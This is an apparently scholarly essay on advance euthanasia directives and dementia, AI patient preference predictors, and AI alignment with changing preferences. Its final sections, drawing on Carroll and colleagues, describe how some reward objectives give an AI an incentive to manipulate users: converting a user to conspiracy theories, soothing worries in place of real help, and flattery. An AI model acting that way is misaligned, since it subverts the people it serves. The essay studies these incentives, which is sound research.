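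Researchers can test whether preferences are stable in mild dementia by asking the same question twice, but once a person no longer understands the question, her answers don't reveal whether she has kept her preference. Wijsbek and Nys think this defeats the objection from response shift, because a person with severe dementia, unlike a person in a wheelchair, can no longer reconsider what makes her life worth living. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who contrasts dementia with the conversion of Saul, the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul. Saul revoked his old values, whereas a person with dementia has merely lost sight of hers. Franklin-Hall's account of enduring interests relies on much the same distinction.

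But people can adapt without reconsidering their values. A dialysis patient's mood may recover while his view of a good life stays the same, and Margo may likewise enjoy her days without having revised hers. If she had refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her reason would be mistaken, even though she could no longer notice the error.

Whether this matters depends on why someone wrote a directive. Den Hartogh writes that coming to enjoy *Teletubbies* would be the worst part of the horror for him, not a consolation. Sandra Demontigny, a Quebec woman with Alzheimer's, has signed an advance request for an assisted death, and CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reports that its conditions include her ability to remember her children. She can object to forgetting them without knowing how it would feel, so telling her that she might be cheerful wouldn't change her mind. Walsh's argument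 is much stronger against a directive written only because the person expected to be miserable. Mrs Cornel had both kinds of reasons. She dreaded what her mother had gone through, and she wanted to part from her husband in a dignified way.

### What her resistance should count for

Even if Mrs Cornel was the same individual throughout and had foreseen her illness accurately, Arends still had to decide how to interpret her saying that help with dying would be going too far.

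Wijsbek and Nys think those words had no authority, because Mrs Cornel no longer understood what euthanasia was and could not have applied the idea to herself. They still sympathize with people who are appalled that a doctor killed a conscious woman who did not know what was happening, and admit that "it smacks of murder". They support the Supreme Court's decision partly because Mrs Cornel was suffering badly. Her directive and her present well-being both favoured ending her life, so her case lacks the conflict that makes Margo's so hard.

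If the patient could not understand Arends's question, her answer was not a refusal. By the same reasoning, she wasn't making a request when she told the staff twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Both could still be evidence of how she felt. A doctor who accepted only her statements about wanting to die would be choosing the remarks that agreed with the directive.

Under the Dutch Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's guidance, a sign that conflicts with a patient's euthanasia request can now count as withdrawing it only if the patient could still form and express a will at the time. Once the patient has lost that ability, doctors consider contrary behaviour only as evidence of the patient's condition and suffering. They don't have to ask whether the patient wants to live or die. If meaningful communication is impossible, they also don't have to discuss when or how euthanasia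 will be performed, since doing so might only cause agitation. When the committees announced the change in November 2020, NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020) reported that a written directive would remain valid even for a patient with deep dementia who no longer knew what they were saying.

These rules would still prevent a doctor from killing a contented patient like Margo. Even if she is in the situation her directive describes, the doctor must find that she is actually suffering unbearably. The Dutch Supreme Court also held that a patient's words or behaviour can block euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she had in mind. But the rules give little protection to someone who is suffering and wants to live. If she fights off the needle in terror, a doctor might treat her terror as further evidence that her suffering is unbearable. A sedative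 given beforehand would remove her last chance to object, whereas Ulysses could keep signalling to his crew even though they could not hear him.

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 2024, as the campaign group AQDMD's *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026) recounts. The statute, *End-of-Life Care* (Québec Official Publisher, 2024), is more precise about the trigger than Mrs Cornel's directive. A professional helps the patient list signs of her illness that a clinician will be able to observe. Once she has lost capacity and shows these signs repeatedly, they count as her consent if the other conditions are met. Two professionals must also have reason to believe that she is suffering unbearably and that nothing tolerable would relieve it. A patient who forgets her children but is happy would not qualify, even if she had dreaded exactly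 that.

The main difference concerns refusal. A Quebec patient can formally withdraw her request only while she has capacity, using an official form that a professional countersigns. But if she expresses a refusal after losing capacity, staff must respect it, and the professional must have her request removed from the register. If she merely resists care, the professional must rule out that she is refusing to die, and record the reasons. *Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) explains that this allows for ordinary reactions, such as flinching at a touch or at the insertion of a drip.

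Quebec professionals must also tell the patient what they concluded from examining her, which gives her a chance to object. Arends probably could not have proceeded as she did under this law. She would have had to show that "going too far" was not a refusal, and she would have struggled to justify a secret sedative because the statute forbids disregarding a refusal "in any manner".

If a refusal can stop euthanasia, patients who refuse everything may lose the death they arranged in advance. Someone with dementia may say no to the injection just as she says no to a bath or dinner. It is also unclear how well she must understand what she is refusing. Requiring her to grasp that she is about to die would protect few people with severe dementia, while counting any "no" would protect nearly all of them but leave some to go on suffering because they refused out of habit.

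The rest of Canada may soon face the same problem. Federal criminal law still prohibits advance requests, and AQDMD reports that some Quebec clinicians held back for fear of prosecution. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) describes a bill that would permit advance requests in provinces and territories with suitable legislation. The bill passed second reading in the House of Commons on 17 November 2026 by 225 votes to 89, according to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026). Magennis and Carlson worry that the bill, unlike Quebec's law, doesn't require clinicians to check the register when a patient loses capacity, so a request might go unnoticed.

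English law does not provide for advance requests for euthanasia, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, lets people make advance decisions to refuse treatment. Such a decision is invalid if the person has withdrawn it while they had capacity, or has done anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". The Act's 2007 code of practice gives the example of Angus, who has refused in writing to be kept alive after a serious injury. Years later, a road accident leaves him paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. He accepts treatment and joins a rehabilitation programme. Someone finds the document only after he loses consciousness. His conduct casts serious doubt on whether the refusal is still valid.

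Angus had capacity when he accepted the ventilator, so he may well have undergone a genuine response shift. Margo's case would be harder. The Act mentions capacity in its rule on withdrawal but not in its rule on inconsistent conduct. On the wording alone, a patient without capacity might therefore invalidate her refusal by pleading for antibiotics. It is less clear that she could do so just by being happy, since she would not have done anything clearly inconsistent with the refusal.

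| | Netherlands | Quebec | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the document can do | Request euthanasia | Request medical aid in dying | Refuse treatment |
| Must the patient be suffering when others act on it? | Yes, unbearably | Yes, unbearably | No |
| Contrary behaviour while the patient has capacity | Can count as withdrawal | Formal withdrawal requires a form | Can withdraw or invalidate the decision |
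| Contrary behaviour after capacity is lost | Evidence about her condition and suffering | A refusal ends the request; staff must assess resistance | May invalidate the decision if clearly inconsistent with it |

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to ask people writing a directive what others should do if they later resist. Kollisch and colleagues describe the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, an American form on which people can choose whether carers should follow their instructions even if they later say the opposite, or whether a surrogate should consider their past wishes but decide according to present circumstances. The form is clearer than the clause Mrs Cornel signed, in which she accepted that she might have changed her mind but did not say what to do if she physically resisted.

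Such a choice would show that the author had thought about resistance and still wanted to go ahead. It could not by itself give her authority over her later self, because anyone who doubted that she could authorize her own death in advance would also doubt that she could authorize others to ignore her protests. It is most useful when the resistance is ambiguous, as when a patient flinches or pushes a hand away, and carers need to know which mistake she would prefer them to make.

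Wijsbek and Nys distinguish killing from letting die. They hold that a doctor violates a patient's autonomy by treating her against a valid refusal, but not by declining to kill her, because nobody has a right to be killed. They don't apply this distinction to resistance, but if they are right, the case for overriding resistance is weaker when a directive requests euthanasia than when it refuses antibiotics. If Arends had stopped when Mrs Cornel half rose, she would not have violated any of Mrs Cornel's rights, but Mrs Cornel would have woken up in the nursing home and gone on looking for her husband at night.

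## AI systems that predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted

Mrs Cornel's directive was hard to interpret, but most patients leave their doctors nothing in writing. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) cite a finding that only about one in three American adults has completed any kind of advance directive. They add that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key treatment decision is made, and that the directives people write are often too vague to settle that decision.

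A relative then usually has to use substituted judgment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Doctors resuscitate her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

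Relatives asked to predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted often guess wrong. The usual evidence is a 2006 review of studies that compared people's own choices in hypothetical medical situations with the choices their relatives predicted. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, cite it as showing that relatives are right less than 70 percent of the time. Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is medically unclear what to do, which is also when doctors most need to know what the patient would have chosen.

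### Two designs

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first design, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. It relies on what similar people say they would want:

1. Researchers survey a large random sample of the public. They ask each person which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which choices.
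3. When a patient loses capacity, staff enter her characteristics and her medical situation.
4. The model estimates how likely she is to want the treatment.

Rid and Wendler suggested that doctors and relatives could simply discuss the prediction, or follow it unless a relative objected. They also considered a stricter rule of following the prediction unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

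For S, such a model might find that most young women of her background would refuse tube feeding. If she has unusual views, it will be wrong about her. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized patient preference predictor, which would learn from S herself:

1. With her earlier permission, or her surrogate's, developers collect her emails, blog posts, medical records and other text.
2. They fine-tune an existing language model on this material, which means continuing its training so that its answers come to resemble hers. They can give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by running the model through them more often.
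3. Her doctors describe the situation and ask what she would choose.
4. The model predicts her choice and, ideally, how certain she would be and how much say she would want her husband to have.

Earp and colleagues call the result a "digital psychological twin". It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not. They expect it to work better if people also answer questions about treatment while they are well, or make a series of choices between, say, a longer life and less pain. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal, is developing a version based on choices in concrete scenarios, and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. The two designs can also be combined by training a model on survey data and then fine-tuning it on one person.

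### What researchers have tested

Starke, Schopp and colleagues reported the first working test in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people, they tried to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6 percent on people whose answers were held back from training. All three models did better than the participants' partners.

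That is only slightly better than the usual figure for relatives. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question also depends on how many people say yes. If two thirds of a group want resuscitation, a program that always answers yes will be right two thirds of the time. The comparison with partners is better evidence, because the partners predicted the same choice for people in the same sample. But the test covered only one question, and even the third model learned from survey data, not from anyone's letters or emails.

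Earp and colleagues had not finished their own language-model predictor when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). A small study in Singapore comes closer to it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to train an AI agent as their future proxy. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, each person's stated values and answers from the previous round, rather than fine-tuning a model. Each participant read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided whether they would want resuscitation. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding.

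Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent. But in nine of those cases, the participant had chosen the opposite before reading the recommendation. The agent matched participants' original choices in 56 cases, or about 75 percent.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 percent accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most relatives manage. But Park's figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If they repeat 80 percent of them, the model's accuracy is 68 percent, which is about what relatives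 achieve. A fair comparison would adjust the relatives' scores in the same way.

Nobody can check these predictions against what an incapacitated patient would have decided. Researchers have to use competent people's answers to hypothetical questions instead, and those people might choose differently in a real emergency. Studies of how well relatives predict a patient's choices have the same weakness, so researchers can still compare relatives with AI systems.

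### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about extending these tools to children, divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that her surrogate should decide the same way. A predictor can help only to answer the question. Critics of these predictors doubt that a correct prediction is enough to respect the patient's autonomy.

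Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss test, argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying her own reasoning. Relatives can do this because they have shared her life, whereas a prediction might be right by luck. Part of their case concerned the language models of 2024, whose answers might support or oppose the same treatment depending on the wording of the question. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the objection about reasoning still applies.

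Earp and colleagues reply that this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a surrogate reports what a patient recently said she wanted, nobody complains that the surrogate doesn't know why she wanted it. But that surrogate only passes on a stated wish, so S's husband is a better comparison. He might be unable to explain why he feels sure she would refuse the feeding tube, and doctors would still take his view seriously. If they may rely on his hunch, it is hard to see why a system with a better record must give reasons for its predictions.

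Another objection is that the patient never agreed to anything. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman's friends may be certain that she would accept a proposal of marriage, but she isn't engaged until she accepts it. Similarly, someone who would probably have signed a refusal of tube feeding hasn't made that decision unless they signed it. The bioethicist Marco Annoni also holds that respect for autonomy requires a specific act by which the patient expressed the preference.

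This is a good reason to rank predictions below directives, and Earp and colleagues accept that ranking. It doesn't show that predictions should rank below relatives' guesses, since S did not authorize those either. The exception is a relative whom the patient formally appointed as her proxy, because she chose him and a more accurate predictor wouldn't justify overriding that choice.

Relatives may find it hard to disagree with a predictor. Starke and Jox expect that once a system has proved more accurate, nobody will feel able to overrule it, and its prediction will in effect become the decision. Earp and colleagues would keep its use optional and leave responsibility with the family and doctors. Experienced surrogates seem to agree. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 supported the idea, but a common view was that the surrogate should determine how the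 decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

### Predicting or searching

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalized predictor is redundant if the patient's records contain her view and misleading if they don't. The paper's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, Alice messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. Her family can read that message, see when she sent it, and follow the conversation around it, whereas a predictor would give them only its conclusion.

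If Alice never wrote about anything relevant, the predictor will still produce an answer, perhaps in her own phrasing. It will rely on patterns learned from other people, as the older design does, but her family may believe they are hearing from Alice.

In a third version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt this, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view that appears most often in the records, even though Alice may no longer hold it.

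Marchegiani would instead use AI as a "patient preference retriever", which would search Alice's records for passages related to the decision. It would quote them with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. Alice's family and doctors would then weigh them. Marchegiani acknowledges that the disadvantage is privacy. In the third version of the case, the search would show Alice's family the doubts she had hidden from them.

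Her argument overlooks cases between these extremes. Alice may never have discussed life support, but she may have left hundreds of small clues in what she wrote about her grandmother's last year, her own illnesses, or needing other people's help. None of them would settle the matter, but together they might make one answer much more likely. A retriever could find the clues, but Alice's family would still have to work out what they add up to, and relatives are not especially good at that. Marchegiani grants that we don't yet know which method would be more accurate, though she thinks a predictor would have to be significantly more accurate to make up for being less transparent. Developers could also combine the two, with a model that reads the retrieved passages, predicts what the patient would have wanted, and quotes the passages it relied on so that relatives could check the evidence.

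### Prediction and planning

Funer and Hempeler don't oppose predictors, but they think helping people write directives deserves at least as much effort. They describe websites and apps that let people explore possible future health states, and hospital record systems that remind doctors to raise the subject. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have persuaded too few people. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed, but blame poor timing and shallow discussions, which they think better tools could improve.

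The ethicist Heidi Mertes objects that the predictor is unnecessarily indirect, because its most useful data would be people's answers to questions about treatment, and anyone willing to answer those could write a directive. A predictor offers the most to people who never planned, but they won't have consented to it either. For them, Earp and colleagues list several options, including asking a relative for consent, using only public information, or not making a prediction at all. They don't choose between these, but they say developers should begin within existing law and ethical standards.

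### Consenting to one's own predictor

One proposed remedy is for people to approve their predictor while they still have capacity. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, the critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya call this a predictor-assisted living will. The person formally consents to the predictor, then confirms that the living will fits their values as these develop. The two doctors think that handing a patient's autonomy to a predictor without such checks would probably be a form of "AI paternalism". Other writers suggest using predictions as a first draft of an ordinary directive, which the person can accept or change.

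Suppose Helen, who is 71 and has heart failure, lets a predictor read her emails and medical records. It drafts answers to twenty questions about treatment. She accepts seventeen and corrects three. She also agrees that doctors may consult it on questions she hasn't considered, but her daughter will have the final say.

| What happened while Helen had capacity | What her doctors later have |
|---|---|
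| She read an answer and accepted it | Her own instruction, as in an ordinary directive |
| She corrected an answer | Her corrected instruction |
| She approved the predictor but never saw this question | Her permission to consult a prediction, but no decision about the treatment |
| She never approved the predictor, and her daughter agreed to it later | Evidence that her daughter may use |

For the twenty questions, the predictor only helped with the drafting, and the doctors no longer need it. A question Helen never saw is harder. People who appoint a proxy already authorize decisions without knowing what they will be, so it isn't strange for Helen to give the predictor the same permission. But her daughter can question the doctors and take responsibility for the decision. Starke and Jox argue that software can never take that responsibility, which may be why Helen gave her daughter the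 final say.

Helen's permission is also only as well informed as her check of the predictor. It was right on 85 percent of her questions, but there were only twenty, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. That range includes the usual figure for relatives, so she can't be confident that the predictor would do better than her daughter. The range also assumes that the questions she hasn't seen are like the ones she has, but a predictor that does well on resuscitation might do badly on amputation.

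Her acceptance may not be independent of the predictor either. In the Singapore study, the agent contradicted people's choices nineteen times, and nine times they agreed with it after reading its reasons. They may have thought more carefully the second time, or the agent's reasons may have persuaded them. If they were persuaded, Helen could sign a document that matches the predictor's output better than her own views. She could guard against this by answering every question before she sees the draft, but that would take as long as writing a directive without help.

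Her consent can't cover everything. She can share her own emails, but she can't give permission for the friends who wrote back. If the developer later replaces the underlying model, she will have checked a different system from the one her doctors consult. Her preferences may also change after her last check, though treatment preferences are fairly stable on average. If she develops dementia and pulls out a drip, the predictor might estimate what she would once have wanted, but her consent to its use doesn't settle whether that earlier preference should outweigh her present resistance. She would have to address that separately, as people can on the Dartmouth form.

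### Former wishes, not improved ones

All these tools are meant to recover what a person valued before losing capacity, not an idealized version of those values. A predictor trained on the letters of Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness should therefore predict that she would refuse a blood transfusion. An accurate predictor would also reproduce her mistakes and prejudices.

Earp and colleagues allow some correction. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would in fact make or the one that best fits her values, and Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a patient wanted to get well but would have refused a drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, they think doctors should not withhold it now. This is a small correction, based on values she already had, and it falls at the short end of Yudkowsky's scale of distance. But someone still has to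 decide which of a patient's wishes express her values and which are only fears, and a doctor who doesn't share the Witness's faith might mistake her refusal for a fear.

Correcting for fear or weakness of will also makes the predictor harder to test. Starke and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's recorded preference. If a participant refused treatment because of a fear of needles, a predictor that allowed for the fear and recommended treatment would be marked wrong. As designers make more of these corrections, the score becomes a worse measure of whether the predictor knows what patients would want better than their relatives do.

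## Whose preferences an AI should serve when they change

A predictor built for an incapacitated patient has a fixed target because the patient can no longer revise the preferences it tries to infer. An everyday AI assistant works for someone who may want something different next month, perhaps because the assistant influenced them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

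The assistant has to side with either the Alice who made the plan, by refusing, or the Alice who is asking now, by placing the order. Asking her what she really wants isn't neutral, because only the later Alice is there to answer.

### The weight decides

Suppose the two Alices would rate the assistant's options like this:

| | Worth to earlier Alice | Worth to later Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold her to the plan | 10 | 2 |
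| Follow her as she changes | 3 | 9 |

Suppose the assistant gives earlier Alice a weight of w and later Alice a weight of 1 − w. Holding her to the plan by refusing the order scores 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, and placing the order scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w. Both options score 6 at w = 0.5. The assistant should refuse the order if w is higher and place it if w is lower.

The ratings show how much each Alice cares, but they don't determine w, the weight given to the earlier Alice's preferences. Designers choose a weight even if they never think about it, because an assistant that always obeys the latest instruction has w = 0 and one that always keeps to the first has w = 1.

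The ratings also have to be on the same scale. Pettigrew (2018) explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves* how gambles can measure the strength of one person's preferences. If Alice is indifferent between a guaranteed meal and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of her best outcome and a 30 percent chance of her worst, the meal is 70 percent of the way up her scale. But the numbers at the top and bottom are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratings of 4 and 18 would describe later Alice's preferences just as well as 2 and 9. With those ratings, however, the assistant should refuse only if w is above two thirds.

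One way to compare the preferences of an earlier and a later self is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a new worst outcome. He proposes that people compare differences in how much they value things instead. Alice might judge that her liking for burgers has grown since January by as much as she preferred soup to salad in January. Two such comparisons are enough to put both selves on one scale. But the later Alice would have to make them, because only she has held both sets of values, and she has an interest in the result.

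### Choosing for changing selves

Pettigrew is writing about people who make decisions for themselves. He considers three existing answers before giving his own.

One view is that a person's basic values never change. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays values the pleasure of eating all week, so a friend bringing ice cream on Friday should bring chocolate. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream, but not for Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She now finds police work too conformist, but she knows that the job would make her value conformity more and that she would end up slightly better satisfied than in conservation. If all she ever valued was getting what she wants at the time, she would have to join the police. She would also have to accept any other change of values, however drastic, that left her more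 satisfied.

People can also have wishes about their own preferences. Giang values seriousness above everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, which gives him a reason to spend time with a more light-hearted friend. Alice may wish she didn't want fast food. But this wish can change along with her appetite, and she may later be glad she stopped worrying about her diet. Pettigrew also sees no reason to give these wishes priority, since someone whose preferences conflict with such a wish could give up the wish just as rationally as change the preferences.

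Philosophers who believe in objective value can treat a change of values as a change of belief about what is valuable. Alice could then treat her future opinion as evidence, like a second doctor's opinion, and act on her best current estimate. This works in every case only if there is a fact about exactly how much better or worse a life in particle physics is than a life in a band, which Pettigrew finds implausible.

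His own proposal is to treat a person as a group of selves and average their ratings, as in the calculation for Alice but with past selves included. Each self's weight depends on its connection to the self who is deciding, through shared memories, shared values, and sacrifices by an earlier self that benefit the present one. For example, Aneri might rate police work 3 now and 10 later, and conservation 5 throughout. Leaving aside her past selves, she should join the police only if her present self gets less than five sevenths of the weight.

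Pettigrew admits that the average can depend on how finely someone describes the options. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. If he considers only whether he becomes the child's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he also distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted child, and allows for how his values would adapt to each, adopting drops to 0. Pettigrew responds that one level of description must be the right one, which an assistant's designers would then have to find.

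The proposal has a bigger problem when someone makes a binding choice. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, although he expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because the retired Fernando's values are far from his present ones and so get less weight. But the retired Fernando could discount the young one for the same reason. Pettigrew compares the deciding self to a chief executive who hands the post on to a successor. That makes sense for Fernando, who can only decide as the person he is at the time. An assistant, however, serves Alice throughout. It would favour her plan if it worked out the weights in January and fast food if it worked them out when she wanted some, so its designers would still have to choose between the two dates.

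### When the assistant changes what Alice wants

The assistant might also change Alice. Carroll and colleagues suppose that its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up sincerely satisfied with a result that might have horrified her when she asked for help.

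AI researchers usually model a task like this as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one with some probability, and a reward function scores the step. The AI's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well, in a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person would judge a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when the AI takes action a in states s and θ. The AI's actions can therefore change the person whose judgment provides the score. Each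 cognitive state has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, which can score any step, even one that happened when the person was in a different cognitive state.

Even if the designers make θ part of the state of the world and use a single reward function, they still have to decide whether to score each step by the person's view at that moment or by an earlier or later view.

In the simplest example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown one at −100 and the AI doing nothing at 10. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same actions at 100 and −100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. The AI should never show him conspiracy theories if it goes by his natural scores, but always should if it goes by his scores as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues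 call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

Most people would side with the natural Bob. But the numbers are the same for Diana, who is tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. In her case, many people would favour the influenced self. So no formula that uses only the numbers can give the answer most people want in both cases.

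### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI in this situation.

| Objective | Whose view counts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each step | Changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | Any influence that wins approval in the end |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Freezing that view |
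| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would probably have had without the AI | No help in improving on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The view at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how views develop | Doing almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present view of the next step only | Quick wins with later costs |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct | Choosing the wrong view |
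| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to have | Doing almost nothing |

Real-time reward and final reward give an AI the clearest incentive to manipulate people. Over three steps, an AI that leaves Bob alone earns 30 in real-time reward. One that shows him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, however much reward it loses at first. Under final reward, the AI doesn't need to plan ahead at all, because final reward uses Bob's new view to score even the step that converted him.

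Under final reward, the only test of a choice is whether the person later approves of it, so the imaginary drug that makes patients grateful for taking it would pass. Pettigrew raises another objection to reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it". Suppose he is choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one, and will be glad of whichever he reads. The bleak one will leave him miserable but still glad that he didn't waste his time on froth. His gladness doesn't show that he chose well, because he is comparing the books only by the standards he got from the bleak one.

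Initial reward removes the incentive to win Bob over, but the AI keeps serving the preferences he had at the start. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will try to convert him back. Serving someone's initial preferences can also cause them to lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. The AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the AI keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

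*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about well-being, describes the same dilemma without any AI. Its machine alters people's brains so that they want everything that happens. Judged by the desires they have afterwards, the operation is a complete success. But if only the desires people have before a change count, nearly every change of desire is a mistake, and nobody should have given up their childhood ambitions. The paper concludes that some desires fit their objects better than others, which requires a standard beyond what the person happens to want. An AI designed on this view would use a privileged reward, and its designers would have to supply the standard. Carroll and colleagues also classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

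Natural shifts reward is less rigid than initial reward, because it lets a person's views develop as they would have without the AI. But it gives the AI no credit for helping someone do better than that, and it would still push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from changing how the person's views develop. In most of the paper's examples, the AI can comply only by doing nothing. Both objectives also require an estimate of what the person would have wanted without the AI, which would be hard to make for someone who has used an assistant for years.

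A myopic AI can't plan to change anyone gradually, but it will serve clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes after the step it optimizes for. A longer planning horizon helps with clickbait but makes matters worse in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

ParetoUD, their own suggestion, requires the AI's policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning at least as good as having no AI by every view the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the designers choose one for which any alternative that is better by one view is worse by another. Suppose that without an assistant Alice would keep to her plan about half the time, and that both earlier and later Alice would rate this 6. Holding her to the plan would lower later Alice's rating to 2, and following later Alice's wishes would lower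 earlier Alice's rating to 3, so the assistant may do neither. If it found a fairly healthy burger that both rated 7, it could order that. This rule protects both Alices, but it leaves her without help where they disagree.

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare training recommender systems on clicks to optimizing real-time reward, and training language models on people's judgments of finished answers to optimizing final reward. The second comparison may help explain why such models flatter their users. Both comparisons are rough and describe the methods of 2024, but they show that developers can adopt an objective without choosing it.

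### Noise, new values and influence

The paper's examples are invented, and it assumes the AI knows exactly what the person wants in every state of mind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, for a general-purpose assistant to aim at satisfying them. They propose that it instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected negotiate and agree on. A good assistant might remind Alice of her plan once and then place the order. Agreement would be harder to reach on more serious requests. Doctors have professional standards, but they still disagree about how early to act on a request like P's.

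In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral judgments vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The main analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks.

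On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. AI models trained on the choices of people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable had error rates 5 to 16 percent higher than those trained on stable people's choices.

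Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over time by considering fewer factors, whereas others seemed to vary at random. An assistant should probably take account of a considered change and ignore a slip caused by tiredness, but it can't tell them apart from a record of choices. Two weeks is also too short to observe many real changes of values, like that of Parfit's nobleman. The study is better evidence of random variation in choices than of such changes, and it shows that a single request is weak evidence that someone has changed her mind.

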